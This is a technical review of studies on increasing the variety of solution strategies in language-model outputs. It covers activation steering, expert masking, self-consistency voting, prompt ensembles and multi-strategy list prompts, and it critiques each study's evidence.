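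Schaeffer and colleagues then kept the sampler fixed and reworded the prompt. They tried five variations on "Write a metaphor about" a topic, with 12 topics, 15 models and 50 responses per combination. One variation told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. The researchers measured the average dissimilarity of the response embeddings and used two measures of how many dimensions the embeddings occupied. The poet prompt raised one of the dimension scores from 13.8 to 44.8.

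The number of ideas changed much less. When a language model labeled the main idea of each response, the effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0 under the poet prompt, but the increase was not statistically significant. The most common idea's share of the responses that the labeler could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the labeler could not classify 39% to 45% of responses to the strongest rewordings, compared with 20% for the original prompt. The researchers did not establish whether the rewordings reduced response quality.

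The re-evaluation shows that an inference-time technique that takes little compute can change the kind of metric the original conclusion relied on. But it gives little evidence that the rewordings produced more ideas, and metaphors are very different from strategies for solving a problem.

The study's labels for time metaphors suggest that rarer ideas can be found in responses that offer several at once. Across the 750 responses to the original prompt, 81% compared time to a river, and 36 other comparisons also appeared. Of those 36, 26 appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. Among responses with a single metaphor, 85% used the river.

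### Steering parallel runs apart

Temperature and cutoffs apply to each attempt separately, so nothing prevents all the attempts from following the same path. Diverse beam search coordinates parallel outputs by penalizing repeated words. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that coordinates them through the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that each layer computes while processing a token.

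Their method, STARS, generates N responses in parallel. At every token, it collects the activation vector h_i of each response at one chosen layer and adds a steering vector v_i to it. With the h_i as the columns of a matrix H and the v_i as the columns of V, the aim is to

maximize log det[(H + V)ᵀ(H + V)], subject to VᵀV = αI.

The determinant is the squared volume that the steered vectors span, so it is small when they point in similar directions. The constraint keeps the steering vectors perpendicular to one another and equal in length. The matrices that satisfy it form a Stiefel manifold, which gives the method its name.

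Suppose two responses have the same activation vector, (1, 0, 0). Together they span no area. Adding (0, 1, 0) to one and (0, 0, 1) to the other produces (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which point 60 degrees apart and span an area of about 1.7. Fully searching for the best vectors to add at every token would be too slow, so STARS makes a single approximate update, which added at most about two seconds per question.

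In the first experiment, small models wrote 20 tests for a computer program, and the measure was the share of the program's lines that the tests executed. With Qwen3-1.7B at a temperature of 1, steering raised the share covered by all 20 tests together from 60% to 91%. It also raised the share covered by a single test from 57% to 82%, and the share of tests that ran without errors from 12% to 42%. Most of the improvement therefore came from better individual tests. Using all 20 tests instead of one added about 9 percentage points of coverage with steering and 3 without.

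In the second experiment, models proposed scientific ideas and GPT-4.1 mini scored them. The score closest to diversity was "fluency", which reflects the number and variety of ideas. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at a temperature of 0.2, steering increased fluency from 2.7 to 5.1 out of 10. Raising the temperature to 1 instead increased it slightly more, to 5.4, and doing both increased it to 5.8.

Neither experiment counted distinct strategies. Two tests can execute different lines while checking a program in the same way, and a fluency score combines variety with quantity. The results also come from a single random seed and models with at most 3 billion parameters.

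### Giving each run different experts

Kalyanasundaram and colleagues did count methods. Their technique, Agent-Conditioned Routing, requires a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses 8 per token.

The technique restricts which experts each of four parallel runs may use. In every layer, it randomly selects 160 experts for all four runs to share and gives each run a private group of 24 from the other 96. Each run can therefore use 184 experts, and the router picks eight of those, as usual. The restriction, called a mask, stays fixed for the first 2,000 tokens and then ends. All four runs receive the same prompt and decode deterministically, so they differ only because of their masks.

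The researchers tested this on 126 mathematics and physics problems. They started with 200 and kept those for which six temperature samples included more than one solution path and at least one correct answer. For each technique, they generated four solutions per problem. Two LLM judges, GLM 5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately read the solutions and counted the problems whose correct solutions used at least two distinct methods. Each solution counted only for its main method, and rewording or reordering did not count as a different method.

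| Technique | Problems with two or more methods, GLM 5.3 | Problems with two or more methods, GPT-5.6 Sol | Correct solutions, GLM 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 15.7 | 25.0 | 93.8% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 18.7 | 27.0 | 95.6% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 16.7 | Not reported | 97.4% |
| Expert masks | 37.3 | 45.0 | 95.8% |
| Request for a different method, with earlier solutions shown | 124.3 | 125.0 | 94.4% |

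The counts are averages over repeated runs, except that GPT-5.6 Sol judged only one run of the last technique. Temperature made little difference between 0.5 and 1.1, where the count never moved by more than three problems and did not rise steadily. Even at the best setting, four samples gave two correct methods on only about 15% of the problems by GLM's count, although the selection favored problems where temperature sampling could reach several paths.

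The masks multiplied the count by 2.0 under one judge and 1.7 under the other. Four human experts, who did not know which technique had produced each solution, reviewed 30 of the problems and found a smaller gain. They counted 12 problems with two or more methods when the masks were used, and 9 with temperature sampling. The solutions were 96% correct with the masks and 98% correct with temperature sampling. On a second model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the experts counted 14 such problems with the masks and 7 with temperature sampling, but only 86% of solutions were correct with the masks, compared with 100% for temperature sampling.

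This is direct evidence about methods, but the judges were told to count different steps within one broad method as diversity. Some of the added methods would probably count as the same method under the stricter rule that Lee and colleagues gave their judge.

It is also unclear why the masks work. When the researchers redrew them at every token, GPT-5.6 Sol still counted 42.3 problems, so most of the gain did not depend on keeping a run on one fixed set of experts. Expert-Sample, an earlier technique that always keeps the router's top five experts and randomizes the other three, did no better than temperature sampling. The gain may come from blocking experts that the router would otherwise choose. Blocking too many experts reduces correctness, which fell to 53% by GLM's count with only 96 shared experts.

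In the last row of the table, the model wrote its four solutions in sequence, and each later prompt included excerpts from the earlier solutions and asked for a fundamentally different method. This produced at least two correct methods on nearly every problem. The model was already capable of using these alternatives, but neither temperature nor masks brought out most of them.

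## Does voting over many answers gain from different strategies?

Extra strategies help only if the system can select a good final answer. When no test suite or other reliable check is available, a common method is to sample many solutions and take a vote. Whether different strategies improve the vote depends on how well the model carries them out and on whether they lead to the same wrong answers.

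### How self-consistency works

The standard form of voting is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, built on chain-of-thought prompting. In a chain-of-thought prompt, worked examples lead the model to write out its reasoning before its answer. Self-consistency then takes three steps:

1. Sample m solutions to the same prompt, with enough randomness that the reasoning varies.
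2. Extract the final answer from each solution and discard the reasoning.
3. Return the most common answer.

In symbols, the system returns the answer a that maximizes Σ_i 1(a_i = a), where a_i is the answer in solution i and 1(a_i = a) is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If seven solutions to the handshake problem end in 10, 10, 20, 10, 9, 20 and 10, the system returns 10.

The method assumes that correct solutions reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while mistakes lead to many different answers. Weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the solution, adjusted for length, made almost no difference. The model assigned similar probabilities to most of its solutions, whether right or wrong.

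In the original experiments, voting over 40 samples per question scored 74.4% with Google's PaLM-540B on the school word problems in GSM8K, compared with 56.5% for a single greedy solution. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%, but the much weaker UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. In most cases, 5 or 10 samples gave most of the gain.

These results do not show that the models used different strategies, because a model with a single sound strategy can also gain from voting if its arithmetic errors lead to many different wrong answers. This probably explains much of the gain on GSM8K, where very few problems passed Lee and colleagues' filter for multiple workable approaches.

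In one problem from the original study, a 60-mile bike trip includes a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and the model must find the distance between the stops. The greedy solution gave 40 miles. One sampled solution used 60 − 20 − 15 = 25, and another used 60 − 15 = 45 and then 45 − 20 = 25. A vote would correct the greedy answer, but the two correct solutions differ little in strategy.

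Self-consistency therefore depends on the variety that sampling provides and doesn't create any. Voting worked less well when Wang, Wei and colleagues generated the solutions with beam search, which keeps the most probable partial texts and produces more similar outputs than ordinary sampling.

Voting also requires a way to tell when two answers match. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice options, but most agent plans and patches have no fixed form. The ten matplotlib patches all differ as text, so each would get one vote. Counting votes by strategy would not help either, because all ten patches share the same wrong one.

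### When votes go wrong together

The mathematical case for voting rests on the Condorcet jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a large enough majority is almost certain to be right. Samples from one model often fail on the same problems, which weakens the case. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

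n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of samples and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples. ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the samples always succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.3, 16 samples carry about as much information as 16 / 5.5 = 2.9 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of samples would carry only as much information as about 3.3 independent ones.

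This correlation can arise even though the software draws each sample separately. Suppose a model solves half the problems in a benchmark 77% of the time and the other half 23% of the time. One success on a given problem doesn't make the next more likely, but across the benchmark, attempts at the same problem tend to share a result, and ρ is about 0.29. More votes raise accuracy on the first half, but they can't raise it on the second half if the wrong attempts give the same answer.

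Wrong answers are especially likely to agree when they come from the same flawed strategy. In the handshake problem, suppose 60% of a model's samples multiply 5 by 4 without halving the result, so they answer 20. The other 40% use the halving solution and answer 10. A second system splits its samples evenly among the flawed count, the halving solution and the arrivals solution. The last two both give 10, so two-thirds of its samples are correct.

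| Number of samples | Vote correct, 60% share the flaw | Vote correct, even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 5 | 32% | 79% |
| 15 | 21% | 91% |
| 101 | 2% | over 99.9% |

For the first system, drawing more samples only makes the wrong answer more certain to win the vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that accuracy was generally higher when more samples agreed, but samples can also agree because they share a flaw.

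An even spread can also hurt. If only one of the three strategies were sound and the other two gave the same wrong answer, the correct answer would tend to lose the vote two to one. A model that usually used the sound strategy would do better without the spread.

*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that, as the number of samples grows, a vote becomes certain to be correct only if the correct answer is the most probable one. With a reliable check, the correct answer needs only some chance of appearing. A new strategy can therefore improve pass@k by occasionally producing a correct answer, but it improves a large vote only if it helps the correct answer become more probable than every wrong one.

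### Holding the number of solutions fixed

Lee and colleagues directly tested the effect of different strategies in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*. For each problem that passed their filter, they reused the plans that had led Qwen3-4B to the correct answer at least once in eight tries.

A solver model then wrote several solutions under each plan. The researchers assembled sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions, divided equally among one, two or four approaches. They picked the plans at random, so only the mix of approaches changed between sets, while the expected quality of a single solution stayed the same.

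They compared voting, best-of-N and pass@k. In best-of-N, a scoring model rates the solutions and the system returns the one with the highest score. Here the scoring model graded every step, and a solution's score was its lowest grade. The results for sets of 16 solutions were:

| Solver model | Approaches covered | Voting | Best-of-N | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | One | 58.1% | 67.0% | 81.7% |
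| Qwen2.5-3B | Four | 64.9% | 72.7% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | One | 45.0% | 46.5% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Four | 57.4% | 54.9% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | One | 65.2% | 72.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | Four | 71.6% | 78.8% | 89.2% |

All nine gains were statistically significant. Variety could also substitute for extra samples. When GPT-4o mini wrote four solutions, one for each approach, voting was correct on 66.0% of problems, slightly more than with 16 solutions that all used the same approach.

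However, the sets with one approach used a randomly assigned plan, which may not be the one the model would have chosen. In the earlier example, where strategy A never works and B works 80% of the time, one attempt with each solves the task 80% of the time. Two attempts with one randomly chosen strategy solve it 48% of the time on average, because the success rate is 96% with B and 0% with A.

If the attempts are independent and one correct solution is enough, any difference between the plans' success rates favors the mixed set in this way. A gain in pass@k was therefore expected, and the experiment mainly shows how large it is. Mixing plans is not guaranteed to improve voting, so the gain there is stronger evidence that variety helps. But the experiment does not compare the mixed set with free sampling, in which the model might already favor the plan it carries out best.

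The plans also came from GPT-5.2, a stronger model than the solvers. When GPT-4o mini wrote its own plans, the voting gain from covering four approaches with 16 solutions fell from 6.4 to 2.4 percentage points. The best-of-N gain was 1.2 points and was not statistically significant.

The benefit also depends on whether the model can carry out the alternative strategies. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one version of Qwen3-4B to write three solutions with different approaches and another to write one approach in three formats. On problems where the original model could carry out the alternatives, the first version was 11.7 points more accurate than the second. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could carry them out, it was 3.5 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the experiment involved retraining, it supports the condition but not a particular inference-time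 method.

### Giving the voters different prompts

A system can also vary the prompts without writing a plan for each problem. The original self-consistency study tested an early version of this idea with Google's LaMDA-137B, which scored 17.1% on GSM8K with one greedy solution. Voting over the greedy answers from 40 orderings of the prompt's worked examples raised the score to 19.2%, while voting over 40 random samples from one prompt raised it to 27.7%. Reordering examples gives the model no new strategy, so this result shows only that changing the prompt is not enough by itself.

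In *Dipper*, Hu, Lau and colleagues (2024) used instructions meant to change the model's reasoning. They ran seven copies of Qwen2-MATH-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and gave each a different general instruction. One was to rephrase the question first, and another was to answer as a scientist would. The copies then voted on answers to problems from MATH.

| Instructions given to the seven copies | Accuracy |
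|---|---|
| None, with ordinary repeated sampling | 55.8% |
| The same instruction for every copy, averaged over the seven instructions | 56.6% |
| A different instruction for each copy | 57.3% |

About half of the 1.5-point gain came from the instructions themselves and half from mixing them. Mixing added about four correct answers on the study's 480 test problems.

The full Dipper method chooses its instructions more carefully. GPT-4o writes 200 candidates, and the system measures the accuracy of each on 20 problems. It then builds the ensemble one instruction at a time, each time adding the one that most increases

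log det(RRᵀ) + α Σ u_i

The rows of R are the embedding vectors of the chosen instructions, u_i is the measured accuracy of instruction i, and α sets the weight on accuracy. The first term is larger when these vectors point in different directions, much like the volume measure in STARS.

This method outperformed ordinary voting at various ensemble sizes, and three copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model. The combined score for accuracy and variety predicted an ensemble's performance best at an intermediate α, and less well when it ignored accuracy or gave it too much weight. But the score measures variety in the text of the instructions, and Hu and colleagues did not count the strategies in the resulting solutions.

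Wang, Chen and colleagues studied varied prompts mainly in cases where one correct solution is enough. In their most successful technique, a language model writes several ideas for solving the particular problem, and the system adds a different idea to each prompt. GPT-4o mini then had 100 attempts per problem:

| Source of the ideas | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | MATH | HumanEval (programming) |
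|---|---|---|---|
| No ideas added | 78.5% | 73.0% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o mini itself | 83.5% | 76.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.0% | 74.0% | 92.1% |
| Four different models | 87.0% | 79.0% | 95.1% |

The multiple-choice result is the hardest to interpret because, with only a few options and 100 attempts, any technique that spreads the answers more widely can produce the correct one by chance. A working program is much less likely to arise by chance, so the HumanEval result is better evidence of useful variety, although its gain was smaller.

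According to the theory, the estimated benefit of using different prompts grows with μ²N / (1 + ε), where N is the number of attempts, μ measures how much the log probability of failure varies from prompt to prompt, and ε limits how much worse an added prompt can be than the original. Good prompts should therefore change the model's results without making it much less accurate overall.

An experiment with five kinds of added text supports this. Ideas about the task worked best. Unrelated ideas, such as flavors for baking recipes, did not improve the results, and neither did repeating the question word for word. In another test, on MBPP programming problems, general problem-solving instructions raised pass@100 from 82.1% to 89.9%. Assigning the model a role, such as mentor or innovator, raised it only to 82.6%.

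Varied prompts did not consistently keep their advantage over ordinary sampling when Wang, Chen and colleagues replaced the answer check with a majority vote on MATH. The prompts did help when GPT-4o mini rated its own solutions to MATH problems. But the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of the ten highest-rated solutions was correct, so this test did not require choosing a single solution. They measured variety only by text similarity, so the study does not show how many new strategies the prompts produced.

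### Different strategies in a mathematics competition

Nitarach tried to improve voting in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each system had five hours and one GPU. The main model was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which could write and run Python code. It made eight parallel attempts at each problem at a temperature of 1, and the system stopped early if four gave the same answer.

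In addition to the original prompt, Nitarach wrote three prompts that each asked the model to use a different strategy: start with small cases, work backwards from the constraints, or classify the problem and apply a standard technique.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original for all eight | 39.3, average of 21 runs |
| Five original, one of each alternative | 40 |
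| Three original, two small cases, two backwards, one classify | 40 |
| Two of each | 38 |
| Small cases for all eight | 37 |
| Backwards for all eight | 39 |
| Classify for all eight | 36 |

Nitarach concluded that assigning different strategies had failed because the weaker prompts lost more accuracy than they gained by making errors less correlated. The high temperature had already brought the correlation close to zero, so the new prompts could do little to reduce it further.

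The scores are too uncertain to establish that explanation. Nitarach reports a single score for each mix, while runs with the original prompt ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. All three mixes fall within one standard deviation of the original prompt's average. Another prompt, which told the model to write code first, scored 41 on its first run but 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it. The results make a large benefit from mixing unlikely, but they do not show that mixing caused harm.

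The evidence that the errors were nearly uncorrelated has a more basic problem. Nitarach estimates the correlation separately for each problem. If v of N votes are correct and p = v/N, the formula is

ρ̂ = (v(v − 1) / (N(N − 1)) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Replacing p with v/N simplifies this to −1/(N − 1), regardless of how many votes are correct. The estimate is therefore always −0.143 for eight votes and −0.5 for three, the values Nitarach reports. Any model would give these values, so they are not evidence that temperature had removed the correlation.

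Other figures in the study suggest that failures did cluster on particular problems. Individual attempts were correct about 69% of the time. If that rate had applied to every problem, 20 attempts at each would almost certainly have solved all 50 at least once. The competition's organizers estimated that 20 attempts would solve only about 45.5 problems in the private set.

That is still about six more than the average vote solved. Nitarach attributes the gap to correct answers that lost the vote, though some of it may come from having 20 attempts instead of eight. A better way to choose among the answers might therefore help more than new prompts.

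### Why the results differ

The two main studies tested different changes. Lee and colleagues varied the number of approaches while keeping the expected quality of a single solution constant. Nitarach replaced votes from the original prompt with votes from prompts that scored up to 3.3 points lower when used alone, so any benefit from variety first had to make up for that loss.

The strategies also differed. Each of Lee and colleagues' plans applied to one problem and had already led a model to the correct answer. An instruction to work backwards is much more general, so it may suit one problem and waste time on another. The model might also ignore it, and Nitarach did not measure whether the eight attempts used different strategies.

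The choice of problems could also explain part of the difference. Lee and colleagues selected problems with at least three approaches that a small model could carry out. Nitarach used the competition's problems unfiltered, and the hardest may have had only one approach that the model could carry out. gpt-oss-120b could also run code and revise its reasoning over several turns, so it may already have tried several ideas within an attempt, leaving less for a new prompt to add.

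Dipper's full method handles weak prompts by testing the instructions before using them, which seems sensible for any system that votes. Suppose the usual strategy is correct 60% of the time, an alternative is correct 35% of the time, and all their failures give the same wrong answer. Splitting the attempts equally lowers the share of correct votes from 60% to 47.5%, so a vote over many attempts would pick the wrong answer. If a reliable check chose the answer instead, splitting would do little harm, because eight attempts would include a correct answer more than 99% of the time either way.

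## What happens when a model is asked to list several approaches?

When a model writes several approaches in one response, it generates each one with the earlier ones in its context, so it can avoid a strategy it has just used. It cannot do this when each response is sampled separately. The most direct evidence about strategies comes from competition mathematics. Other studies mostly measure the variety of ideas in creative writing, open-ended questions and research proposals.

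### Why a list differs from separate samples

Separate samples from the same prompt x are independent. The probability of getting the strategies s_1 to s_k in that order is

Π p(s_i | x).

In a list, the probability of each strategy also depends on the ones before it:

Π p(s_i | x, s_1, …, s_(i−1)).

Suppose a model solves the handshake problem by halving 95% of the time and by arrivals the other 5%. Two separate samples include both strategies only 9.5% of the time. If the prompt instead asks for a list of two different approaches, the first will probably still be halving. But if the model switches strategy for the second approach 60% of the time, 60% of the lists will include both strategies.

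This dependence may help explain why, in the expert-mask study, showing the model its earlier solutions and asking for a different method worked much better than temperature sampling. The prompting technique used a separate call for each solution, while a list puts them all in one response.

A model writes each item in a list with the earlier items in its context, so later items may repeat a misreading in the first or be influenced by its answer. Agreement within a list is therefore probably weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples, and a system that votes over answers would do better to collect them separately.

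### Defining a distinct strategy in the prompt

A plain prompt leaves the model to decide what counts as different. A more careful one includes a definition, like the prompt that Yang and colleagues used to compare models' strategies with human ones:

| Prompt | Wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | Solve this problem in several different ways. |
| With a definition (paraphrased) | Solve this problem using several distinct strategies. A strategy is distinct if it depends on a different key idea that makes the problem solvable. Changes in the algebra, the order of calculation or the amount of explanation do not count. |

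Their problem about towers of colored cubes shows why the definition matters. A child has 2 red, 3 blue and 4 green cubes and builds a tower of 8, leaving one cube out. The task is to count the possible color patterns. Here are three correct solutions:

| Solution | Calculation | Family in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Put the leftover cube on top, so that each tower matches exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes | 9! / (2! 3! 4!) = 1,260 | Matching |
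| Count separately the towers that leave out a red, a blue or a green cube | 280 + 420 + 560 = 1,260 | Cases |
| Start with every sequence of eight colors and remove those that use too many cubes of a color | 6,561 − 5,763 + 462 = 1,260 | Cases |

In the third calculation, 5,763 is the sum of the numbers of sequences with too many red, blue or green cubes. Subtracting it removes sequences with too many of two colors twice, so the calculation adds back 462.

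Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the first solution and GPT-5.4 the third. In the catalogue, the second family would also include a solution by generating functions, which encode the cases as algebra. A model could therefore list four solutions to this problem but get credit for only two strategies.

A model may not follow the definition it is given, and the name of a listed strategy can be misleading. One task was to find the largest set of numbers from 1 to 25 in which no two add up to a third. Claude Opus 4.6 gave one of its strategies a title that mentioned linear programming and sumset theory, but the strategy compared the set with a shifted copy of itself, an argument already in the catalogue. Yang and colleagues did not test the plain prompt, so it is unclear how much their definition helped.

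### Verbalized sampling

A list prompt can also request a probability for each response, as in *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). For example, a model might be asked for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. Software can then draw one of the five using those probabilities.

They based the method on an explanation of mode collapse that they call typicality bias. Human raters tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their preferences rewards a response partly for being typical. In their model, the reward for a response y is

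r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is its real quality, π_ref is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. Post-training usually maximizes the reward while penalizing departures from the base model, with a weight β on the penalty. The best policy under that objective is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(y)/β).

Suppose three jokes are equally good and the base model tells them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If α/β is 2, training cubes these probabilities and rescales them, so the model then tells the most common joke 88.5% of the time and the other two 11.1% and 0.4%.

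Zhang and colleagues argue that the effect depends on what the prompt requests. The most typical response to a request for one joke is a familiar joke, while the most typical response to a request for several jokes with probabilities is a list, which can include much more of what the base model learned.

The main tests of verbalized sampling used poems, stories, jokes, simulated dialogue and open-ended questions. In creative writing, it produced responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, and more capable models tended to gain more. Mathematics appeared only in synthetic problems for training other models, so the results don't show that the method finds new strategies for solving a problem.

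The explanation may also apply less well to problem solving. Raters could favor a familiar solution over an equally correct unusual one, but an automatic checker would mark both correct.

### Comparing lists with human strategies

Yang and colleagues tested four leading models on 80 problems from the AMC and AIME, two American mathematics competitions. Each model answered their multiple-strategy prompt and a prompt that asked for one solution. The catalogue of 217 strategies came from solutions on Art of Problem Solving, an online community.

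GPT-5.4 and a smaller Gemini model compared each solution with the catalogue to identify its strategy, and judged whether the solution was valid. People settled the models' disagreements. In a sample of solutions where the models agreed on the strategy, human coders chose the same label 85% of the time, so the counts are approximate. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested.

| Model | Valid distinct strategies | In the catalogue, out of 217 | Not in the catalogue |
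|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 184 | 150 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 152 | 128 | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 151 | 130 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 110 | 100 | 10 |

Gemini listed an average of 2.3 valid strategies per problem and Claude 1.4, compared with 2.7 in the catalogue. The prompt did not specify a number, so the models may have fallen short partly because they stopped before listing every strategy they could have produced.

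The models missed different strategies. Together they covered 175 of the 217, or 81%, while Gemini alone covered 69%. Joint coverage was 97% in algebra but only 72% in geometry, where Claude alone covered 30%.

Of the 50 valid strategies the models found outside the catalogue, 36 were in combinatorics and probability. In one problem, a person starts at 0 and tosses a coin eight times, moving up one for heads and down one for tails. The task is to find the probability of reaching 4 at some point. The catalogue's four strategies counted the successful paths in different ways.

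Gemini used the reflection principle instead. If a path reaches 4 but ends below it, reversing every move after the first visit to 4 produces a path that ends above 4. This pairs each path that ends above 4 with exactly one that reaches 4 but ends below it. Nine paths end above 4 and 28 end at 4, so 9 + 9 + 28 = 46 of the 256 paths succeed.

This is a standard method in probability, so its absence is better evidence that the catalogue is incomplete than that the model is original. The catalogue had only one human strategy for each of 13 problems, and the models added 15 others across eight of those problems.

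### What the shortfall means

The catalogue pools solutions from many people, who had years to post them for the older problems, while each model had one query per problem. The comparison therefore does not show that a person asked for several strategies would list more than a model. Testing that would require giving individual human solvers the same prompt.

The problems and their solutions are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. If so, the coverage figures partly measure how well a model recalls published strategies.

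One query also understates what a model can list. Yang and colleagues ran the prompt twice more on 20 of the problems, for which the catalogue had 55 strategies:

| Model | Catalogue strategies after one run | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 37 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 28 | 36 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 27 | 30 |

The second run added considerably to the strategies DeepSeek and GPT found, but the third added at most three for any model. After three runs, the best model had found only 71% of the catalogue. These runs repeated the same prompt, apparently without showing the model its earlier lists. Showing the model those lists and asking for different strategies might have produced more, but the study did not test this.

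The study also did not count the strategies from repeated sampling with the single-solution prompt. Its results show how much of the human catalogue a list covers, but they do not show how much of that coverage comes from asking for a list.

### The effect on accuracy

Asking for several strategies could make a model less accurate, because it has more to write and may spend less effort on each solution. Three of the four models showed little change:

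| Model | One solution | Several strategies, at least one with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 86.2% |

Claude's accuracy fell even though the second score is more lenient. It solved eight problems only when asked for one solution, and one problem only when asked for several strategies. A difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Since the researchers ran the same test on four models, one such result is only moderate evidence of a real effect.

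Four of the eight lost problems were in geometry. In one, the task was to find the area where two triangles overlap inside a regular hexagon. Partway through a listed solution, Claude reached the correct area, 15√3/32, but then checked it using the wrong corner points and ended with 3√3/8.

The prompt asked for concise strategies, but this one contained a long calculation full of corrections. The model may have done much of its reasoning while writing the list, when it should have been summarizing solutions it had already worked out. The single-solution prompt also asked for brevity, so that request alone would not explain the fall.

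The four models mostly ran on their providers' default settings, with unmatched token budgets. These differences may partly explain Claude's lower accuracy and shorter lists, so the study is weak evidence for ranking the models.

### One list or several agents?

Developers often run several agents with different roles to get varied ideas. These agents usually share one model, so a fair comparison would be with a single agent given the same instructions. *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* (Cui, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison on 300 open-ended questions, such as what people could do with a brick or what would change if nobody could lie.

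For each question, the model first wrote up to 16 perspectives, such as ethical implications or psychological effects. The researchers then collected one answer per perspective in three ways:

- **One list:** a single call received all the perspectives and wrote all the answers.
- **Agents in sequence:** each call received one perspective and the answers written so far.
- **Agents in parallel:** each call received one perspective and could not see the other answers from that round.

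They repeated the process for four rounds, adding all the previous answers to the prompt each time. To measure diversity, they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many different answers a set contains. It is calculated from the similarities between the answers' embeddings:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, scaled to add up to 1. A set of identical answers scores 1, and a set of k completely dissimilar answers scores k. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 together score about 1.4.

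The list was the most diverse with all three models tested, and its advantage grew with the number of answers. These are the scores for 16 answers in the first round, using one of the study's three embedding models:

| Model | One list | Agents in sequence | Agents in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.67 | 4.75 | 4.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.40 | 5.51 | 4.17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.66 | 6.38 | 5.24 |

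The list was also much cheaper. With 16 answers, parallel agents cost about 8.5 times as much and sequential agents about 12 times as much, assuming output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens. Most of the extra cost came from sending the same instructions and earlier answers to every agent.

Cui and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much each answer can draw on the others. In support of this, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell as the 16 answers were divided among more parallel calls, from 6.67 with one call to 6.39 with two, 6.01 with four, 5.35 with eight and 4.20 with sixteen. The parallel agents also improved in the second round, when they could see the answers from the first.

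Seeing earlier answers explains only part of the gap between parallel agents and a list. Agents working in sequence could also see earlier answers, but they closed only about a fifth of the gap with GPT-4.1 mini and about three-fifths with Gemini.

The researchers hypothesize that a model learns from human writing that items in a list should differ. A simpler possibility is that the single call received all 16 perspectives at once and could plan around them, while each sequential agent received only one of them.

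The quality check offers limited reassurance. GPT-4o screened about 210,000 answers from lists and parallel agents for clear logical errors and flagged only 74, most of them from parallel agents. Two people then reviewed all 74, along with 326 randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o had passed. They agreed that 28 of the flagged answers and 4 of the passed answers contained errors.

The other four errors were among the 326 answers that GPT-4o had passed. At that rate, the full set would contain about 2,600 errors that GPT-4o missed. This estimate is very rough because it rests on four cases, but it suggests that GPT-4o caught only a small share of the errors. The screening therefore cannot show that lists are as sound as separate answers.

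The study also measured variety using embeddings and word overlap, which can count a reworded idea as a new strategy. Its questions have no single correct answer, so a list can become more varied without each idea having to work.

### When agents discuss their ideas

The agents in that study saw one another's answers and were told not to repeat them. Agents that have to agree on a shared result may behave differently. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied groups of agents that discussed a topic and then produced one research proposal. For each type of group, they ran 50 separate discussions on each of 20 topics and measured how much the proposals differed.

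How much the proposals varied depended heavily on the agents' roles and the group's structure. Proposals from leaderless groups of early-career researchers had a Vendi score (a measure of diversity) of 8.08, compared with 4.65 for those from experts in different fields. An LLM judge rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88. Proposals from groups led by a senior expert varied about as little as those from agents with no assigned roles.

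The researchers attribute the narrowing to the combination of expertise and hierarchy. Seniority alone does not explain it, since senior roles produced more varied proposals than junior ones when all the agents spoke as equals.

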